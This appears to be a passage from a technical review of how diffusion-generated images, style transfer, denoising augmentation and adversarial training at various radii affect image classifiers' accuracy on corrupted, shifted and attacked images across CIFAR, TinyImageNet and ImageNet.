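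## Generated images without full-strength adversarial training

Most networks trained on generated images were also trained on full-strength attacks, usually at 8/255, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes accuracy on corrupted images. Adding generated images to ordinary training raises corruption accuracy by about as much as it raises clean accuracy. Without generated images, weakening the attack from 8/255 to 1/255 raises corruption accuracy by about nine points, though networks tuned for corruption have almost no defence against attacks at 8/255.

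### Generated images in ordinary training

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small ImageNet photographs in 200 classes) without adversarial attacks. For each CIFAR dataset, they used a million of the EDM images that Wang and colleagues released. They replaced some of the original images in each epoch with generated ones, so training took no longer.

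The table shows the effect of generated images when the only other augmentation was crops and flips. Corruption accuracy covers the usual 15 corruptions for CIFAR-10 and all 19, including the four development corruptions, for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Network | Clean: without → with (%) | Corruption: without → with (%) | Corruption drop: without → with (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-4 | 94.6 → 95.8 | 71.6 → 72.8 | 23.1 → 23.1 |
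| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-4 | 77.4 → 80.3 | 48.8 → 52.0 | 28.6 → 28.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-201 | 75.9 → 79.1 | 48.2 → 51.6 | 27.7 → 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 | 77.5 → 81.2 | 46.3 → 52.2 | 31.2 → 29.0 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet-28-4 | 62.0 → 73.4 | 24.6 → 33.7 | 37.3 → 39.6 |
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet-201 | 60.8 → 73.7 | 21.4 → 32.9 | 39.3 → 40.8 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNeXt-29 | 63.8 → 74.6 | 21.6 → 32.3 | 42.2 → 42.3 |

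In three of the four CIFAR comparisons, generated images change the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images by 0.3 points or less, close to what theory predicts for images that add no information about fog or blur. The exception is ResNeXt on CIFAR-100, where the drop shrinks by 2.2 points. On CIFAR-10, generated images also raise accuracy by 4.3 points on a second set of corruptions, chosen to differ from the usual ones, so gains on corrupted images don't match gains in clean accuracy for every type of corruption.

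The TinyImageNet gains are much larger, but the generator for those images was trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. Its training data included many photographs that were not in the classifier's training set, so the generated images are partly a substitute for extra real data.

The network trained on generated images scores 72.8% on CIFAR-10-C, still 20 points below the best entry on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard, and generated images alone do very little to close that gap.

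### Style transfer and the CIFAR-10-C record

To get further, Siedel and colleagues repainted some of the images in the style of paintings. Their method, AdaIN, passes a training image and a painting through VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. It then gives the image's features the mean and spread of the painting's features:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

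Here c stands for the features of the training image and s for those of the painting, with means μ and standard deviations σ computed separately for each channel. A decoder turns the result back into a picture. The objects keep roughly their original shapes but take on the painting's colours and textures, so the classifier has to rely more on shape.

They drew the styles from 1,000 paintings and combined style transfer with TrivialAugment. The next table shows all the combinations for a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-100. Each result is the best of three runs.

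| Other augmentation | Clean, no generated images (%) | Clean, with them (%) | Corruption, no generated images (%) | Corruption, with them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.43 | 80.26 | 48.84 | 51.96 |
| Style transfer | 78.94 | 81.25 | 62.27 | 63.69 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.85 | 82.27 | 65.87 | 67.10 |
| Both | 82.09 | 82.40 | 70.10 | 71.56 |

Combining style transfer, TrivialAugment and generated images raises corruption accuracy by 22.7 points over the baseline. Style transfer and TrivialAugment alone raise it by 21.3 points, and adding generated images raises it by only another 1.5. With TrivialAugment, generated images raise corruption accuracy by about a point more than they raise clean accuracy, so they may have a small benefit specific to corruption.

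On CIFAR-10, the best network reached 93.54% corruption accuracy and 97.01% clean accuracy after 600 epochs. It also used Random Erasing, which blanks out part of an image, and patches of random noise of types that do not appear in the test set. NoisyMix, the previous best method, reached 92.8% when Siedel and colleagues trained it for the same number of epochs, about 0.7 percentage points lower. Much of the new result comes from ordinary augmentation. In 300-epoch runs, TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise together reached 91.71% without generated images or style transfer, and adding both raised this to 92.41%.

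The gains are larger on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100-C, the best network reached 74.9%, against 72.8% for NoisyMix. For TinyImageNet-C, the paper gives 50.86% in its abstract and 50.15% in its results table, both far above NoisyMix's 41.3%. All of these results use information from outside the original training photographs, through the paintings and the ImageNet-trained VGG-19.

### Why a worse FID did no harm

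Applying style transfer to some of the generated images can raise accuracy even though it worsens their FID, the usual measure of image quality. On CIFAR-100, when 70% of the training images were generated, clean accuracy was highest with 40% of the generated images stylised, and corruption accuracy was highest with 50%. The FIDs at those settings were 9.6 and 13.1, compared with 3.3 without stylisation. On CIFAR-10, stylising all the generated images raised the FID from 2.5 to 52.0.

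AdaIN is designed to change the kind of feature statistics that FID compares, so the rise in FID is almost inevitable. It shows that the textures have changed, but not that the objects have become hard to recognise. When Wang and colleagues worsened FID by cutting sampling steps, they probably degraded the objects too, which would explain why FID predicted accuracy better in their experiments.

Siedel and colleagues suggest that diffusion images have good shapes but slightly unrealistic textures, which style transfer replaces. In their tuning runs on CIFAR, stylising a larger share of the generated images than of the originals worked best, which fits this idea. The ablation supports it less, because style transfer alone added 13.4 points of corruption accuracy on CIFAR-100 without generated images and 11.7 with them. If style transfer mainly repaired flawed textures, it should have added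 more when generated images were present.

With style transfer and TrivialAugment, the best share of generated images was about half, compared with 70% to 80% in Wang and colleagues' adversarial training recipe. Half may be an overestimate, because the generator had been trained on the images that Siedel and colleagues held back for tuning.

### Adding noise to real images and removing it

A diffusion model can also alter existing photographs instead of inventing new ones. Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023), in *DiffAug*, add a random amount of noise to a training image and then apply the diffusion model once to remove it:

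$$\hat{x}_t = x_t + \sigma^2(t)\, s_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Here x_t is the noisy image, σ(t) is the strength of the noise, and s_θ is the diffusion network's estimate of the direction towards more likely images. The classifier trains on both the original image and the altered one, with the same label. Altering an image takes much less computation than generating one from scratch.

The result is nearly the original photograph when little noise is added, but it can be unrecognisable when a lot is added. Some altered photographs of dogs look more like buildings, so their labels are wrong. These wrong labels seem to do little harm, perhaps because the images with the least accurate labels also look the worst, so the classifier can learn to be less confident about them.

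Sastry and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-C at severity 5, the highest level, so these results are not comparable with averages over all five levels. For a ResNet-50, ImageNet-C accuracy rose from 17.9% to 20.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.2% to 76.0%. Adding the method to AugMix raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 2.8 points.

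Unlike extra generated images, DiffAug improves corruption accuracy without improving clean accuracy. Averaged over five classifiers, it added 4.9 points on blur and 2.5 on noise, but only 1.0 on weather and 0.8 on digital corruptions. The large gain on blur makes sense because a single denoising step produces an average of the clean images that could have given rise to the noisy one, and such averages are blurry. DiffAug probably works in part by training the classifier on images similar to the corrupted test images, which a generator of sharp, clean photographs does not produce.

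The same technique helps more at test time. Sastry and colleagues raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 20.9% to 32.2% by averaging its predictions over several noised and denoised copies of each test image, which took about half a second per image.

### Weaker attacks

Kireev and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10-C, their ResNet-18 scored 73.8% when trained at 8/255, slightly below the 74.5% from ordinary training, but 82.7% when trained at 1/255. Clean accuracy at 1/255 was 93.3%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. The usual radius of 8/255 is therefore a poor choice for corruption robustness, and conclusions drawn from networks trained with it do not apply to adversarial training in general.

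At the smaller radii they replaced multi-step PGD with a single gradient step, which made training only about 60% slower than ordinary training. The benefit also held for a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, which scored 84.8% at its best ℓ∞ radius, compared with 75.6% for ordinary training. That is about the same as the corruption accuracy estimated above for the much larger WideResNet-70-16 trained at 8/255 with 50 million EDM images. If only corruption robustness matters, choosing a better radius appears to help about as much as adding all those images and using the larger network.

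The best radius depends on the corruption. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18s trained against ℓ2 attacks, for which 0.5 is the standard radius.

| Corruption | No attack (%) | Radius 0.01 (%) | Radius 0.1 (%) | Radius 0.5 (%) | Radius 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
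| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

At a radius of 0.1, clean accuracy is 1.5 points lower than with ordinary training, but accuracy in fog is 11 points lower. So even with weak attacks, lower clean accuracy can't explain most of the loss in fog.

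Adversarial training helps against corruptions much larger than its training radius. A typical CIFAR-10-C corruption changes an image by an ℓ2 distance of 2 to 10, dozens of times the best radius. Kireev and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random Gaussian noise, which has a far larger norm than the adversarial perturbations. A network trained only on noisy images had a corruption accuracy of 80.5%, and it did best at roughly the noise strength it was trained on and worse at weaker noise. They argue that random noise of one strength controls the average loss at one distance from the image, while adversarial training controls the worst loss at every distance up to the radius. This explains why adversarial training avoids overfitting to one noise strength, but doesn't fully explain why it helps so far beyond the radius.

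They then extended the attack to the network's internal features. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), starts from LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, based on a network's internal activity. Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow. RLAT instead adds a small harmful change δ at the input and at several later layers, without requiring that any real image could produce those internal changes:

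$$\max_{\|\delta_l\|_2 \le \varepsilon_l} L\big(g_L(\dots g_1(x+\delta_1)\dots + \delta_L),\, y\big)$$

Each g is one stage of the network, and each ε_l limits the change at that stage. One gradient step is enough to find all the changes. A ResNet-18 took 1.8 hours to train, compared with 9.4 hours for an earlier LPIPS method.

| Training, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
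|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 |
| Adversarial, best ℓ2 radius | 93.6 | 83.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| AugMix with consistency loss and RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 |

On CIFAR-10, RLAT adds 9.5 points of corruption accuracy to ordinary training but only one point to the full version of AugMix, which suggests that the two methods fix many of the same errors. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, RLAT alone raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.8%, so the large gain on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to bigger images.

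### The price under attack

High corruption accuracy gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks at 8/255. Li and colleagues attacked two of the top models in RobustBench's corruption ranking, CARD-Deck and Kireev and colleagues' network combining AugMix with RLAT, which Li and colleagues list as PLAT. Both models have accuracies above 80% under distribution shift, but robust accuracies of 1% or less under the MM5 attack.

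An attack at 8/255 is a harsh test for PLAT, which trained only against much smaller changes. Kireev and colleagues found that RLAT alone made a network substantially more robust to ℓ2 attacks with radii up to 0.5 than ordinary training did. But neither of these networks provides the protection needed at the standard radius.

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, avoid part of this choice by running two classifiers and mixing their output probabilities:

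$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{standard}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x)$$

Suppose the robust classifier's weight in the mixture, α, is 0.6. At worst, an attack makes the standard classifier assign probability 1 to a wrong class, which adds 0.4 to that class's score in the mixture. The mixture still classifies the image correctly if the robust classifier's probability for the right class leads every other class by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. In a test with a robust ResNet-18, the median lead was 0.93 on attacked images that it classified correctly.

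The mixture works because robust classifiers tend to have low confidence when they misclassify clean images, so the standard classifier can correct them. When the same ResNet-18 misclassified a clean image, its wrong answer led by only 0.43 on average, while the standard classifier's correct answers led by 0.98.

In the full method, a third network sets α for each image, based on features from both classifiers. Bai and colleagues trained this network on clean and attacked images and let the attacks target it as well.

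The robust part of their best CIFAR-10 system is Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million images generated by EDM. The standard part is a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of photographs, so the system also relies on extra real data. The table gives Li and colleagues' results, with robust accuracy again measured under MM5.

| System | Generated images | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Robust (%) |
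|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | No | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 |
| PLAT | No | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing | In the robust part | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| Its robust part alone | Yes | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 |

Mixing raises shifted accuracy by 3.0 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.2 points. Higher clean accuracy accounts for about 1.9 points of the gain, according to Li and colleagues' trend line. The rest could easily come from the ImageNet-21k photographs, since one of the natural test sets, CINIC-10, consists of ImageNet photographs. The improvement can't be attributed to the generated images, because the robust part was already trained on them.

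The trade-off is slightly worse under AutoAttack, with robust accuracy falling from 70.69% to 68.06%. The two attacks differ by 1.4 points on the mixture, much more than the benchmark's average of 0.16, so MM5 probably overstates the mixture's robustness a little. This is also a reason for some caution about the mixture's most impressive result, a mean accuracy of 46.7% under unfamiliar attacks, compared with 35.8% for the robust part alone.

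### The missing experiment

Kireev and colleagues varied the radius but used no generated images. Siedel and colleagues varied the share of generated images without adversarial training. Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images in full-strength adversarial training but did not report corruption accuracy. None of these papers varies both the radius and the amount of generated data.

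A useful experiment would train one network design at radii of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with separate runs at each radius using zero, one million and 20 million generated images. Every run should use the same augmentation and number of weight updates, and each setting should be repeated with at least three random seeds. The experiment should measure each network's clean accuracy, its accuracy on every corruption type, and its robust accuracy at both its own training radius and 8/255. Researchers could choose the best radius using the four development corruptions and keep the 15 test corruptions for the final comparison.

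Existing results suggest that generated images might increase the best radius. On CIFAR-10, a million EDM images raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points in ordinary training and by 6.6 points in adversarial training at 8/255, though the latter used a larger network. Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline in corruption accuracy at large radii to falling clean accuracy. If they are right, generated images should help corruption accuracy most at those radii, and training at 2/255 or 4/255 might then reduce corruption accuracy only slightly while giving much better protection against attacks. Fog and contrast could prevent this, because accuracy on both starts to fall at the smallest radius tested and keeps falling as the radius grows.

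## Generated images in adversarial training on ImageNet

Generated images help less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In the best-matched experiment, four million generated images raised robust accuracy by 3 to 5 points and clean accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points. None of the papers with these ImageNet results reports accuracy on ImageNet-C or on natural shifts, so the effect on corrupted images can only be estimated.

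### What changes at this scale

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a 224 × 224 pixel image from the standard ImageNet test has 49 times as many, so each attack step takes far more computation on ImageNet. Generating images is also slower. Sehwag and colleagues sampled 100,000 ImageNet images at 64 × 64 pixels in about the time they needed for a million CIFAR-10 images, so each ImageNet image took about 11 times as long.

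Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, a given number of generated images also adds fewer images to each class. A million generated images is 100,000 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 per class on ImageNet, which already has about 1,200 photographs per class.

Adversarial training on ImageNet usually uses a perturbation radius of 4/255, instead of the 8/255 that is standard on CIFAR-10. In the toy model of Schmidt and colleagues, halving the radius cuts the number of training examples needed to a quarter, but ImageNet images also have 49 times as many pixel values, which raises the number needed sevenfold. The sevenfold figure is probably too high for photographs, because neighbouring pixels in a large image are so alike. The model therefore gives no clear reason to expect extra images to matter more or less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

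Some ImageNet experiments also start from a network pretrained on a huge collection of photographs. Such a network may already have learned much of what it could learn from generated images.

### TinyImageNet and the generator's training data

TinyImageNet has 100,000 training photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, from 200 of ImageNet's classes. Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy on it by 5.1 points with a million generated images, but their generator was trained on all of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues tried one generator trained only on TinyImageNet and another trained on ImageNet. All the networks in the table are WideResNet-28-10s trained at 8/255.

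| Source of generated images | Generator's training data | Mixing ratio | Epochs | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 400 | 51.56 | 21.56 |
| EDM | TinyImageNet | 0.4 | 400 | 53.62 | 23.40 |
| Earlier diffusion model (Gowal and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.3 | 800 | 60.95 | 26.66 |
| EDM | ImageNet | 0.2 | 400 | 65.19 | 31.30 |

Images from EDM raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points when the generator was trained only on TinyImageNet and by 9.7 points when it was trained on all of ImageNet. About four fifths of the larger gain therefore seems to depend on photographs that are not in the classifier's own training set. ImageNet has more than twice as many photographs of each TinyImageNet class, as well as 800 other classes. The mixing ratios also differed, but small changes in that ratio had little effect on CIFAR-10.

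It is less clear why the generator trained only on TinyImageNet helped so little. The CIFAR-100 generator also had just 500 photographs per class to learn from, yet its images raised robust accuracy by much more. Larger images are harder to generate well, so poor image quality is a plausible cause. Wang and colleagues report FIDs for their CIFAR-100 and SVHN generators but not for the TinyImageNet one.

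The ImageNet-trained generator also raised clean accuracy by 13.6 points. This should help accuracy on corrupted images too, as similar images did when Siedel and colleagues used them in ordinary training.

### A first attempt on ImageNet

Sehwag and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes but shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and trained at a radius of only 2/255. To save computation, they used "free" adversarial training, which reuses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update. The table compares this experiment with two of their others. All three use a ResNet-18 and images from a diffusion model. CelebA is a set of portraits that they sorted into four classes by sex and whether the person is smiling.

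| Dataset | Radius | Real images | Generated images | Generated per real image | Clean gain (points) | Robust gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50,000 | 10 million | 200 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | 8/255 | 120,000 | 1 million | 8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2/255 | 1.2 million | 400,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The gain on ImageNet is so small that it could easily be due to chance. A million BigGAN images did no better, raising robust accuracy by 0.1 points and lowering clean accuracy by 0.3 points.

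This is weak evidence that generated images can't help on ImageNet, because using only one for every three real images left little chance of adding variety. Matching the CIFAR-10 ratio would have required 240 million generated images, which would have taken about seven years to produce on the team's four graphics cards. The network was also small for a task with 1,000 classes, so it may have had trouble fitting even the real photographs.

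The CelebA images are just as large and the gain there was bigger, so image size alone doesn't explain the result. But part of the CelebA gain came from a weak baseline. Compared with TRADES, generated images added only 1.5 points of robust accuracy on CelebA and nothing to clean accuracy.

### Four million images and pretrained networks

Huang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2026. They used LightningDiT, a transformer-based diffusion model, to generate four million images of 256 × 256 pixels, about three for every real photograph. They trained a ViT-B/16 and a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B. Both started from DINOv3, a family of vision models pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled photographs.

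Training lasted 100 epochs and used the TRADES loss, with an attack radius of 4/255 and three attack steps per image instead of the ten usual on CIFAR-10. Each epoch took about 20 minutes on four H100 graphics cards, so one run took roughly 33 hours. The figures below are means over three runs. The ℓ2 attack has a radius of 2, and no network was trained against it.

| Network | Generated images | Clean (%) | Robust, 2/255 (%) | Robust, 4/255 (%) | Under ℓ2 attack (%) |
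|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91 | 61.31 | 49.40 | 40.01 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 | 65.26 | 54.34 | 43.54 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75 | 63.22 | 51.62 | 53.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67 | 65.65 | 54.88 | 50.75 |

Generated images raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 points for ViT-B/16. Clean accuracy rose by 2.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. These gains are well above the variation between runs, so generated images help on full-size ImageNet photographs, but they help less than on CIFAR-10, where a million EDM images added 9 points of robust accuracy and 6.6 points of clean accuracy to a WideResNet-28-10.

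The ℓ2 results are more worrying because ViT-B/16 lost 2.5 points against this unfamiliar attack, although ConvNeXt-B gained 3.5. ViT-B/16's results with generated images varied more than usual, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point over three runs, but the loss is probably still real. Generated images can therefore make an ImageNet network more robust to the attack it trained on but less robust to another. This matters for corruption robustness because fog and blur differ from the training attack far more than an ℓ2 attack does.

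Feature alignment, which trains the classifier to form features like those of a diffusion model, raised clean accuracy by about 2.5 points for both networks without any generated images. For ViT-B/16, that is more than twice the gain from generated images. Generated images raised robust accuracy more than alignment did. Using both gave the best results, with ConvNeXt-B reaching 76.30% clean and 56.42% robust accuracy, and ViT-B/16 reaching 76.86% and 55.53%. With alignment, ViT-B/16's accuracy under ℓ2 attack also rose, to 55.81%, instead of falling.

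Starting from a pretrained network had an even larger effect. Huang and colleagues also trained ViT-B/16 from scratch and reached 70.69% clean and 48.06% robust accuracy. They compare this run with the DINOv3 network trained on generated images, so it presumably used generated images too. If so, starting from DINOv3 added 4.0 points of clean accuracy and 6.8 points of robust accuracy. They report no run from scratch without generated images, so it is unclear whether generated images help more when the network hasn't already learned from a huge set of photographs.

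Earlier networks also did well without relying on generated images, as far as the published descriptions show. Li and colleagues list two ConvNeXt-B networks from 2023. One has 76.7% clean and 56.0% robust accuracy, both higher than for the DINOv3 version with four million generated images. The other has 75.1% clean and 52.4% robust accuracy. Both robust accuracies were measured with MM5, not AutoAttack. On ImageNet, the rest of the training recipe can matter as much as generated images.

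### An estimate for shifted images

OODRobustBench includes 56 ImageNet networks trained at 4/255. For ImageNet, its shifted accuracy combines ImageNet-C with four natural shifts:

- ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected to match the original;
- ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because several ResNet-50s got them wrong;
- ImageNet-R, artistic renditions such as drawings and sculptures;
- ObjectNet, photographs of objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

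The published results are enough to recover the trend line, as they were for CIFAR-10:

$$\text{predicted shifted accuracy} \approx 1.02 \times \text{clean accuracy} - 36.3$$

The next table applies this line to the networks of Huang and colleagues. The last two columns are estimates, not measurements.

| Network | Generated images | Clean (%) | Estimated shifted accuracy (%) | Estimated clean minus shifted (points) |
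|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91 | 37.1 | 34.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 | 39.7 | 34.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75 | 39.0 | 34.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67 | 40.0 | 34.7 |

Generated images should raise accuracy on shifted images by about 2.5 points for ConvNeXt-B and 0.9 for ViT-B/16. The line relating clean to shifted accuracy has a slope close to 1, so the drop from clean to shifted images should stay at about 35 points. By the same line, feature alignment alone should add about 2.5 points for each network, so it may be the better choice for a transformer used in bad weather.

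Robust accuracy carries over less well to shifted images. Its line has a slope of about 0.49, so the estimated gain on these images under attack is 2.4 points for ConvNeXt-B and 1.6 for ViT-B/16, about half the gain on the original test set. A network with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images would reach only 43% on shifted ones, compared with 66% for CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues found a slope of roughly 0.1 for robust accuracy in fog on ImageNet, far below the average. At that slope, generated images would add about half a percentage point for ConvNeXt-B and a third of a point for ViT-B/16. These figures are for foggy images under attack, not for fog alone.

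### Why the estimate could be wrong

ImageNet networks with nearly the same clean accuracy can differ in accuracy on shifted images. Li and colleagues tested two ViT-B networks from different teams. Their clean accuracies were 73.0% and 72.8%, but their accuracies on shifted images were 42.4% and 39.9%. That 2.5-point gap is as large as the gain predicted for ConvNeXt-B.

How far a network is from the line also depends on its design. In one comparison of four designs, a ResNet-152 was 1.7 points below the line and a ViT-B was 1.8 points above it. This makes the estimated accuracies in the table unreliable, but it affects the estimated gains less because each gain compares two networks of the same design.

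The slope may also be too low for modern networks. Among three ConvNeXts from one team, the largest has 2.9 points more clean accuracy than the smallest and 4.5 points more shifted accuracy, or about 1.5 points for each point of clean accuracy. At that rate, ConvNeXt-B would gain nearly 4 points of shifted accuracy from generated images instead of 2.5. However, adding generated images may not have the same effect as making a network larger.

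DINOv3 makes the estimate more uncertain. Its pretraining photographs probably cover many conditions that ImageNet's don't, so a network that starts from it may do better on shifted images than the line predicts. Adversarial training can reduce that advantage. Four million images in the style of ImageNet could speed up the loss or limit it by reducing overfitting, and clean accuracy doesn't show which happens.

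An average also reveals little about performance under particular shifts. Clean accuracy poorly predicts accuracy on ImageNet-A and under noise, fog and contrast changes. Relying less on fine detail seems to help adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise and blur, but this benefit may be smaller on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues found that an ordinary ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than their ordinary CIFAR-10 network did, so adversarial training has less of that reliance to remove. This would fit the earlier finding that adversarially trained ImageNet networks did no better than standard ones on ImageNet-C.

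Testing the four networks in the table on ImageNet-C would settle most of this. The test set has 50,000 images in each of 75 versions, but classifying them all once without an attack should take less computation than one epoch of the adversarial training. ViT-B/16 would be the more informative of the two designs, because its clean accuracy barely rose and its accuracy under ℓ2 attack fell. If it still gained several points on the fog or blur images, clean accuracy could not explain the improvement.
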